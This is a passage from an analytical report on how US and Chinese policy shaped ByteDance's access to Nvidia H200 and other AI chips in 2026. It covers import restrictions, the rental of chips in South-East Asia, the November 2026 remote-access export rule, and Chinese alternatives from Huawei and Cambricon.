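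Washington may have contributed to the shortfall, since in August it had still not put its 15% share of H20 sales into a regulation. But in November 2025 Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said large orders never came because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Chinese companies could by then buy domestic chips about as good as the H20, so Beijing gave up little by discouraging purchases of it. The H200 was a harder decision for Beijing because no Chinese chip came close to it.

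### Approvals without deliveries

In January 2026, the month the US rule on H200 licences took effect, Chinese customs authorities told import agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. About two weeks after the customs order, Beijing partly changed course. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were still waiting, according to The Standard. One of the four said the approvals came during a visit to China by Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

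If the three companies had shared the 400,000 equally, ByteDance could have bought about 133,000, many more than the US later allowed. But the approval came with conditions that officials had not yet decided. A fifth person told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive and that customers with approvals were not placing orders.

Officials had earlier discussed requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in a fixed ratio to H200s. If ByteDance had to spend as much on Chinese chips as on Nvidia's, a budget of 100 billion yuan would buy half as many H200s.

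On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of enforcing export controls, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Huang announced in March that H200 production had restarted but gave no date for deliveries, The Next Web reported.

In April Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had effectively fallen to zero. Nvidia had held about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips before the US tightened its controls, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026).

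By mid-May, Nvidia had still delivered no H200s to the companies with US approval. TrendForce reported that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that some people in the Chinese government were pressing to block the purchases altogether or review them more strictly. Huang, a late addition to President Trump's trip to Beijing that month, went to push the sales forward, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick blamed Beijing for the lack of deliveries.

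### The first chips and the Hong Kong arrangement

In July, Chinese officials told ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. The Information reported this at the time, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. In January, three companies alone had received conditional approval for twice that number, so Beijing had become considerably stricter by July.

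On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, so deliveries had begun by then, seven months after Trump announced the sales. In late August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still expected no data-centre revenue there.

ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each within a few weeks, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web. Other Chinese companies expected similar amounts. ByteDance's share would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers and was half the trial order it had been planning in December 2025, before anyone knew how many chips either government would allow.

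The Chinese government told the companies to keep the chips outside mainland China, but let them use Hong Kong. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so a chip in a data centre there has not entered the mainland. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing can send a training job to Hong Kong over a network link and copy back the finished model. This should work almost as well as having the servers nearby, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters to a training job that runs for weeks. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H200s would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, which a single data centre can supply.

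Hong Kong was also a practical choice because more than half of China's chip imports already pass through it. They were worth $124 billion between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web.

ByteDance was still subject to US controls under the arrangement. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department also made clear that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate.

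Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland, while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. One person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months, AsiaOne reported. This matches the Financial Times' figure, although Reuters did not name the companies.

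The two reports differ on where the chips went. Reuters' sources said China had let some H200s in, whereas the Financial Times had reported that companies had to keep theirs outside the mainland. Beijing may have made exceptions or relaxed the instruction after September. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' questions, so its 10,000 chips could be inside or outside mainland China.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

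China's industry ministry and its planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions in November either. Beijing's reasons therefore have to be inferred from what unnamed people and American officials have said, and from the effects of the restrictions.

The reason sources mention most often is that Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, which would lose orders from ByteDance and others if the H200 were freely available. In June Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for AI data centres in China, according to The Next Web, and it presumably wants much of that money to go to Chinese suppliers.

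The July terms fit this explanation well. Beijing was willing to allow H200s for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind, but wanted companies to use domestic processors for inference. Chinese chipmakers would keep the larger number of customers they could already serve, and ByteDance would get some H200s for the work that domestic chips could not yet do.

Beijing also feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. After the reversals over the H20 in 2025, a company that built its data centres around Nvidia risked losing access to new chips at short notice. In the spring of 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two regulations on supply chain security, and officials began searching more widely for important technology that depended on foreign suppliers, TrendForce reported.

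The chips also had to pass through the United States for the 25% duty and the laboratory test, and someone might have tampered with them there. TrendForce and The Decoder both reported that this detour raised security concerns in Beijing.

Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the pattern of restrictions better than security alone does, however. If Beijing had believed that the H200 contained a backdoor, it would have had good reason to keep the chip away from training as well, since a company's most valuable models and data pass through the chips that train them. It would also have had reason to stop mainland engineers from using H200s in Hong Kong over a network. Security probably mattered more as a reason for officials to examine each purchase, and as an argument for those who wanted to stop the sales altogether.

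The policy was expensive for companies that needed computing power. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is more than 750,000 yuan (roughly $112,000) per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

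Beijing did not cause the whole price increase. Kress said in November that customers elsewhere were paying up to twice the original price to renew long contracts for Hopper chips, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Nvidia's earnings call. Still, the high prices make weak Chinese demand an unlikely reason that ByteDance received so few H200s.

### How much of the delay came from Washington

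Until the spring, both the US and Chinese governments were holding up the sales. The US government took five weeks after Trump's announcement to publish its rule, then put the sales through a security review and argued with Nvidia about customer checks. ByteDance could not have received a licensed H200 in January even if Chinese customs had let it through. The zero sales that Peters reported in February are therefore weak evidence of which government was more to blame.

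The US licences had removed that obstacle by mid-May at the latest. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, since his department had set many of the conditions, but people familiar with the Chinese side gave Reuters much the same account in May and again in November. The Hong Kong stockpile also supports that account. If 600,000 chips had already reached Hong Kong, American conditions were no longer keeping most of them off the mainland.

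Beijing's restrictions explain why ByteDance had only 10,000 of the 75,000 H200s that its licence allowed. The US terms contributed indirectly, because routing the chips through the United States added to Beijing's security worries. The terms also capped ByteDance's purchases at about a tenth of its plan.

By July, Beijing was considering fewer than 200,000 chips for all companies together, whereas ten US licences of 75,000 each would have allowed 750,000. Even without any American limit, ByteDance would probably have received only a small fraction of what it wanted, so Washington was not responsible for nine tenths of the shortfall. In January, by contrast, Beijing's conditional approval allowed more chips than the licences the US later issued.

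### Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales and the halt

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, much more than earlier reports of deliveries had suggested, but only about 2% of its $115.8 billion in reported revenue that quarter. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, gave the China figure on the 17 November earnings call and added, in a statement quoted by Reuters, that "we are no longer shipping" these products there. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg article, also report the sales figure and the halt.

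Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the following quarter in a regulatory filing the same day, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That forecast is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia had made the same assumption in August about the quarter in which those sales then brought in $2.4 billion. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence.

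Kress did not explain the decision, but three developments may have contributed to it. The first is that 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, so Nvidia had little reason to send more. It could also sell its chips easily elsewhere, since its cloud customers were using all the Nvidia computing power they had.

The US government had also issued new export rules on 16 November, the day before the call, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia may have stopped because of the rules, or because it expected the government to become less willing to approve sales to China.

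Nvidia's leadership also changed. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned on 12 November after the disclosure of personal conduct that the board considered inconsistent with the company's standards. Technopolis News linked the resignation partly to a relationship with the head of a firm under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that the episode brought closer scrutiny of Nvidia's China business.

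On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Deccan Chronicle reported. Caixin judged the new management clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been.

The timing suggests that American politics had more to do with the halt than Chinese restrictions did. Those restrictions had been in place all year, and Nvidia had kept shipping chips despite them. It announced the halt five days after Huang's resignation and one day after the new rules. But Kress did not say when the last shipment left, so Nvidia may have stopped shipping before either event.

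### The plan, the licence and the deliveries

The table below compares what ByteDance planned to buy with what each government allowed and what is known to have arrived. It values each H200 at $20,000, the price reported for the trial order, and measures each amount against 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion). The second row assumes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have shared the January approval equally.

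| Stage | H200s for ByteDance | Value | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of December 2025, if it all went on H200s | 715,000 | $14.3 billion | 100% |
| Conditional Chinese approval, January 2026 | about 133,000 | $2.7 billion | 19% |
| US licence | 75,000 | $1.5 billion | 10% |
| Known deliveries by early September 2026 | about 10,000 | $200 million | 1.4% |

At the higher reported price of $27,000, the 10,000 chips would be worth $270 million, or 1.9% of the plan.

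ByteDance may have received more since September. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales consisted only of H200s, it would have sold about 120,000 at $20,000 each, or 89,000 at $27,000. The Financial Times' report accounts for only 20,000 of these. The rest could easily have gone to other companies, since ten licensed buyers with about 10,000 chips each would have received 100,000. To receive its full 75,000, ByteDance would have needed most of the chips Nvidia sold in China that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report in November that several major companies had about 10,000 each.

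The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's figures. At the same prices, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion to $16 billion, at least five times what Nvidia said it had sold. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia or another seller may still have owned many of the chips. Reuters' sources may also have overestimated the number. If the stockpile is real, ByteDance could receive more H200s from it without a new shipment from Nvidia, if Beijing agreed and the US licence remained valid.

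The count also leaves out any H200s ByteDance obtained indirectly. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not say how many or who had bought them. Nvidia may also have made some deliveries between the end of its quarter on 25 October and the halt.

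## How much Nvidia computing does ByteDance use outside China?

ByteDance can also rent Nvidia chips outside China. It does not publish how many it rents. The largest arrangement with a reported size is a plan for about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, which would be roughly as fast as 82,000 H200s. Foreign data centres needed no US licence to rent such chips to ByteDance until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began requiring one for all but small amounts.

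### Why renting was lawful

US export controls mainly govern where goods, software and technical knowledge go. When a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to ByteDance, the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance's engineers use them over a network from Beijing. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on a processor that it could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

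In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not change that position.

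Equipping its own sites was harder for ByteDance. Since November 2023, Nvidia has needed a licence to sell its advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Singapore or Thailand. Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would probably refuse a licence for B200s in a data centre that ByteDance owned abroad, but ByteDance could rent the same chips nearby without one. The company could still equip its own sites with ordinary servers, or with processors too weak to need a licence.

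Renting also avoided Beijing's import restrictions, because the chips never passed through Chinese customs, and it let ByteDance use Blackwell chips such as the B200, which Nvidia could not sell to China.

### What ByteDance rents and what it owns

The Malaysian plan is the only one for which the reports give both a chip type and a number. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each system is a rack of 72 linked chips, so the total is about 36,000 chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would own and run the cluster and ByteDance would use it for research and development. The servers would come from Aivres, which builds machines around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia considered the arrangement lawful as long as the cluster complied with US export controls.

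A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, more than twice as many as an H200. The cluster would therefore have about eight times the arithmetic speed of the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by September. It would also be slightly faster than all 75,000 H200s in ByteDance's US licence combined.

But the newspaper described a plan, so the chips can't be counted as delivered. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then operating with only about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard. Aolani would need about 25 times as much to carry out the plan. ByteDance was also discussing more chip capacity in Indonesia, The Decoder reported.

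DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company expanding in the Malaysian state of Johor, provides a second sign of ByteDance's presence in Malaysia. A single customer provided 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Reuters believed that customer was ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. This share doesn't show how many Nvidia chips ByteDance uses there. The same article cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that ByteDance and Alibaba were training AI models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

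The largest project by value is in Thailand, where ByteDance is the investor. TechNode (2026) reported that in May 2026 Thailand's Board of Investment approved a plan by TikTok's Thai subsidiary to spend 842 billion baht (about $25 billion) on servers and data storage in Bangkok and two neighbouring provinces. The plan made up almost 90% of the value of the six projects the board approved together. CnTechPost's *TikTok wins approval for $26 billion data center expansion in Thailand* (2026) converts the same sum at a slightly different exchange rate.

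The board had approved an earlier TikTok project in January 2025. TikTok's Singapore subsidiary would invest $3.8 billion in data hosting and start service in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok gets nod to invest US$3.8bil in Thailand data project* (2025). The 2026 project expands TikTok's existing infrastructure, so the two sums may overlap.

The $25 billion can't be counted as spending on Nvidia chips. Descriptions of the project mention servers, storage and data processing, which a video app needs in large amounts, but they don't name an AI chip. A TikTok subsidiary would also need a US licence to buy Nvidia's advanced chips, because its parent is Chinese. The same caution applies to ByteDance's additional data centre in Finland.

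The table lists these projects. "Owned" means that a ByteDance company is investing in the equipment, though it may still rent the building.

| Country | Project | Owned or rented | Nvidia chips | Reported amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Aolani Cloud cluster | Rented | About 36,000 B200s, planned | More than $2.5 billion of hardware | The Standard |
| Malaysia | DayOne data centres in Johor | Rented, if ByteDance is the customer | Not given | 69% of DayOne's revenue | 황 |
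| Indonesia | Talks on more capacity | Not given | Not given | Not given | The Decoder |
| Thailand | TikTok project of January 2025 | Owned | Not given | $3.8 billion | Free Malaysia Today |
| Thailand | TikTok project of May 2026 | Owned | Not given | About $25 billion | TechNode |
| Finland | Additional data centre | Not given | Not given | $1.2 billion | The Decoder |

These projects can't be added up to a number of chips, but earlier reports suggest the scale. ByteDance reportedly planned to invest $6.8 billion in training abroad in 2025, enough to buy the hardware for almost three clusters like the Malaysian one. That cluster would also equal only about 8% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies rented abroad. ByteDance's total could therefore be several times larger than the Malaysian cluster.

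### How rent hides Nvidia chips from the budget

If ByteDance bought the Malaysian hardware, its capital expenditure would rise by about $2.5 billion, or 17 billion yuan, in the year of purchase. If it rents the hardware, its capital expenditure doesn't change, because Aolani buys the hardware and ByteDance pays a monthly or yearly fee. Spread evenly over five years, the cost of the hardware alone would be about $500 million a year, and Aolani would have to charge more than that to cover electricity, staff, interest and its profit.

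Companies typically treat overseas rent as an operating cost, according to Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex*. Under International Financial Reporting Standards, however, a company that leases specific equipment for more than a year normally records the right to use it as an asset. A cloud contract, in which the supplier decides which machines to use, is usually a service. In both cases, the rent rarely appears in the capital expenditure figures that companies and newspapers quote.

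ByteDance's use of Nvidia chips can therefore be much larger than its capital budget suggests. Nvidia's sales to China also exclude the chips ByteDance rents, because the buyer is a server builder or data-centre company outside China. ByteDance could have bought hardly any H200s in 2026 and still trained its most important models on Nvidia hardware.

Reuters, The American Bazaar and The Daily Star do not make clear whether the 100 billion yuan included chips for ByteDance's own sites abroad. But US policy made it even harder to buy chips for those sites than for its sites in China, so most or all of the money was probably for chips in China, with rented computing power as an additional expense.

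### The clarification of May 2026

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued a short notice about the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025 the Biden administration had moved the requirement for the strongest chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration later declined to enforce. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied outside China.

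The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to keep applying for licences whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. The guidance does not name any company.

Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without the necessary licences, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Until further notice, BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the export rules to keep using and servicing the hardware they had. It did not order anyone to switch off chips bought this way.

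The notice removed any doubt about ByteDance buying advanced chips through a foreign subsidiary, but it did not cover renting. If anything, it made companies like Aolani more useful to ByteDance, which could rent the same chips from them.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental route less than six months later, with a rule that it released in mid-November and that took effect on 19 November. The rule puts a condition on the chips that a data centre receives, without declaring renting itself to be an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. This applies to data centres in any foreign country and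 to indirect access through another company. An operator that first serves other customers and later switches to ByteDance also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit equals about 757 H200s, or 94 full eight-chip servers. At $20,000 each, those chips would cost about $15 million. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, estimated from its speed, so a data centre could provide only about 330 of them. That is enough to fill four of the 72-chip racks, while ByteDance's Malaysian plan involved 500 racks.

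ByteDance can't easily avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. The 12 million applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share resources and balance work as a unified whole (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Separate small sites would be of little use for a large training run, though they could still serve chatbot users. But if ByteDance shifted requests between sites as demand changed, those sites might count as linked.

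BIS also added a licence requirement for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files the necessary reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than Aolani can, but it still needs a licence to rent ByteDance more than the limit. A few days before the release, 황, citing The Information, had listed these five countries plus Norway and South Africa.

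Finland is not on the list, so a Finnish company can still import the chips for European customers. A supplier would need a licence to sell ByteDance advanced chips there because ByteDance is headquartered in China, and the 12 million limit would apply if ByteDance rented them instead.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that want to keep growing, because they will need more American chips. Operators with enough hardware have less to lose, at least until their chips fail or become outdated.

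The legal position of these older sites may be disputed. The rule contains claims about past deployments that Morrison Foerster considers significant but contestable. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they had good reason to rely on when they signed their contracts. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

### The exemption for recommender systems

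The remote-access licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, which BIS does not consider the same threat to national security. TikTok depends on this kind of system to choose videos. An operator that rents chips to ByteDance for this purpose can therefore exceed 12 million TPP without a licence if it meets reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

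The same chip can switch between recommending videos and training a language model. Since ByteDance's apps share one infrastructure, an operator may struggle to tell which task its chips are doing. The operator can measure how much electricity the machines use and how much data they exchange, but a customer that rents whole servers normally keeps its programs private. ByteDance may have to set aside machines for recommendation if it wants operators to rely on the exemption.

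BIS attached the exemption to the remote-access requirement, but its summary of the five-country requirement lists an exemption only for American companies. New chips for TikTok's recommendations in Malaysia or Thailand would probably still need a licence if a local company bought them, so the exemption is most useful for chips already running and for new chips in countries other than those five.

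It could also help ByteDance's AI work indirectly. If TikTok can keep running its recommendation models on rented Nvidia chips abroad, ByteDance does not have to use its scarcer licensed chips for them.

### The political setting and the first effects

The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. That affair centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, including to Chinese technology groups. Megaspeed maintained that it complied with all export laws, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters article.

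The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the rule, although it falls under the Commerce Department, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". The disagreement makes it hard to predict how many licences data centres that serve ByteDance will get.

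On 12 November Reuters reported that large Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule arrived, according to 황. The contracts they signed may be worth little if the operators can't get licences by February.

Nvidia reacted quickly, telling partners in the region by 1 December that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The pause does not take away chips that ByteDance already rents, but it could delay any cluster still waiting for hardware.

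Banks became more careful too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans totalling $7.8 billion for data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Reportedly, no borrower had cancelled a project. DayOne is especially exposed because it raised about $3.7 billion in October to expand in Johor and gets more than two thirds of its revenue from one customer.

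Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that rely on Chinese demand may now be at risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the controls to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new sites. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reported that Malaysia was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips.

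Critics also questioned the breadth of the BIS rule. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) argued in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The threshold is equivalent to 757 H200s, which supports her argument, since a single large training cluster can contain tens of thousands of chips. Supporters would answer that a higher limit would let ByteDance train a strong model at one site. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years. AsiaOne reported that Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expected the rule to affect China far more than blacklisting a single company would.

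China's Commerce Ministry objected at once, warning on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing later called the controls "economic coercion". Its position is a little awkward, because it had itself kept most H200s out of mainland China during the year. But Beijing's import restrictions still left ByteDance free to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and the American rule threatens that supply just as the company is planning its 2027 budget.

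## What did ByteDance turn to instead of the H200?

ByteDance turned mainly to Chinese chips from Huawei, Cambricon and smaller suppliers, and continued to develop its own accelerator. It also ordered a very large number of Nvidia workstation cards, although Nvidia did not plan commercial deliveries before 2027. These chips can handle much of the computing needed to answer users, but they are weaker than the H200 for training large models, and most were scarce by the end of 2026.

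### Nvidia's workstation card

In September 2026, Nvidia released the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in October. Reuters didn't report ByteDance's share, but a third of the order would be worth at least $11.4 billion, about 80% of what ByteDance originally planned to spend on Nvidia chips.

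A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped the US would allow stronger chips. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that this hope had faded by October. Renting chips abroad was also getting harder even before the US restricted it in November. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers.

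A workstation card is a poor substitute for an H200 in a large cluster mainly because it exchanges data with other chips more slowly. H200s in the same server can exchange data over dedicated connections at 900 gigabytes a second. Workstation cards usually rely on standard expansion slots, which carry about 128 gigabytes a second in the fifth generation of PCIe. (Both figures count traffic in both directions.) When a model is spread over thousands of cards, each workstation card would spend much more time waiting for data from the others.

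The cards also have less memory than data-centre chips, so a large model needs more of them, which increases the traffic between cards. The extra cards add to electricity and other running costs (정, 2026, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*).

These weaknesses matter less for inference, because a model that fits on a few cards needs little communication with the other cards. The three companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to Stan.

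The cards may also be able to do some training. In early tests, ByteDance and other Chinese companies linked large numbers of them and found that they could pre-train small AI models, 정 wrote, citing The Information. Pre-training is the first and most demanding stage of training. Researchers often try out ideas on small models, so this would be useful to ByteDance, but it doesn't show that the cards could train a model with trillions of parameters.

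Nvidia can't supply nearly as many cards as Chinese companies want. Reuters reported total Chinese orders of more than six million, while one source said Nvidia could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. Another source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. At that rate, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would get a combined 150,000 to 300,000 cards, or 50,000 to 100,000 each if split equally.

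In November Bloomberg reported an even smaller supply, tens of thousands of cards or about 1% of the orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. That estimate covers only the next few months, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Two sources in Stan's article expected Nvidia to reserve much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

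By December Chinese orders had passed ten million cards, 정 reported, and Nvidia planned to make six million over the next one to two years. Ten million would cost about $110 billion, almost four fifths of what Rhodium Group expected 13 listed Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. Many buyers have probably over-ordered, as they may have done with the H200, so ByteDance's order is weak evidence of how much it will spend.

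In early December the card still complied with US export rules, and Nvidia could sell it in China. The halt Nvidia announced in November covered its licensed Hopper chips, not this card. The US or Chinese government could still stop the sales, as each had done with earlier chips Nvidia made for China.

### Huawei

According to TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese site Icsmart, ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. The initial order was reportedly worth tens of billions of yuan, and Huawei was expected to start delivering soon. The report came out two days before the South China Morning Post reported the Nvidia plan.

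The 40 billion yuan for Huawei doesn't fit into ByteDance's first budget for 2026. In February, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) cited one person as saying that more than half of a budget of over 160 billion yuan would go to Nvidia chips and ByteDance's own chip. If about 75 billion yuan went to everything other than processors, as in the Financial Times' split, only a few billion would be left for Huawei. ByteDance could more easily have afforded the 40 billion after May, when it raised the budget and gave Chinese chips a larger share.

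Huawei's planned production is another reason to doubt the 40 billion yuan figure. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its new 950PR chips in 2026, at around 50,000 yuan ($6,900) each, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). At that price, 40 billion yuan would buy 800,000 chips, more than Huawei planned to ship to all its customers. Even at 70,000 yuan, the price of a version with faster memory, ByteDance would take about three quarters of the planned shipments. The 40 billion yuan may include older Ascend chips or complete servers, or it may have been a target that Huawei couldn't meet.

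Still, ByteDance had good reason to want the 950PR, which works better with code written for Nvidia's CUDA and responds faster than Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C. Huawei had struggled to sell large numbers of the 910C to big private technology companies, which had mostly written their programs for CUDA rather than Huawei's own system, CANN. Customer tests of the 950PR had gone well by March. ByteDance and Alibaba then planned to place orders, but Huawei did not expect full-scale shipments until the second half of the year.

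The 950PR improved on the 910C more in software than in hardware. It has only slightly more raw computing power, and Huawei designed it mainly for inference. The cheaper version uses ordinary DDR memory, which delivers data more slowly than the high-bandwidth memory in an H200 and so limits how fast the chip can produce a long answer. But it costs about a third of the $20,000 reported for an H200, so ByteDance could buy more of them.

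### Cambricon and the smaller suppliers

Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip specialist, probably depends more on ByteDance than Huawei does. Cambricon's largest customer, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Tom's Hardware, citing Caixin, reported that ByteDance had pre-ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips.

Cambricon reported revenue of 6.5 billion yuan in 2025 and shipped an estimated 116,000 accelerators, an average of about 56,000 yuan each. At that average, the order for 200,000 chips would be worth roughly 11 billion yuan. Cambricon's cloud products brought in only 6 billion yuan from all customers in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce, so the company can hardly have delivered the whole order in those six months.

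Cambricon's 2026 target was about 500,000 accelerators, more than four times its estimated 2025 shipments. Up to 300,000 of these would be the Siyuan 590 and 690, its most powerful chips, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Tom's Hardware. ByteDance's pre-order would take two thirds of those. China's limited manufacturing capacity may affect how many chips Cambricon can ship as much as demand does.

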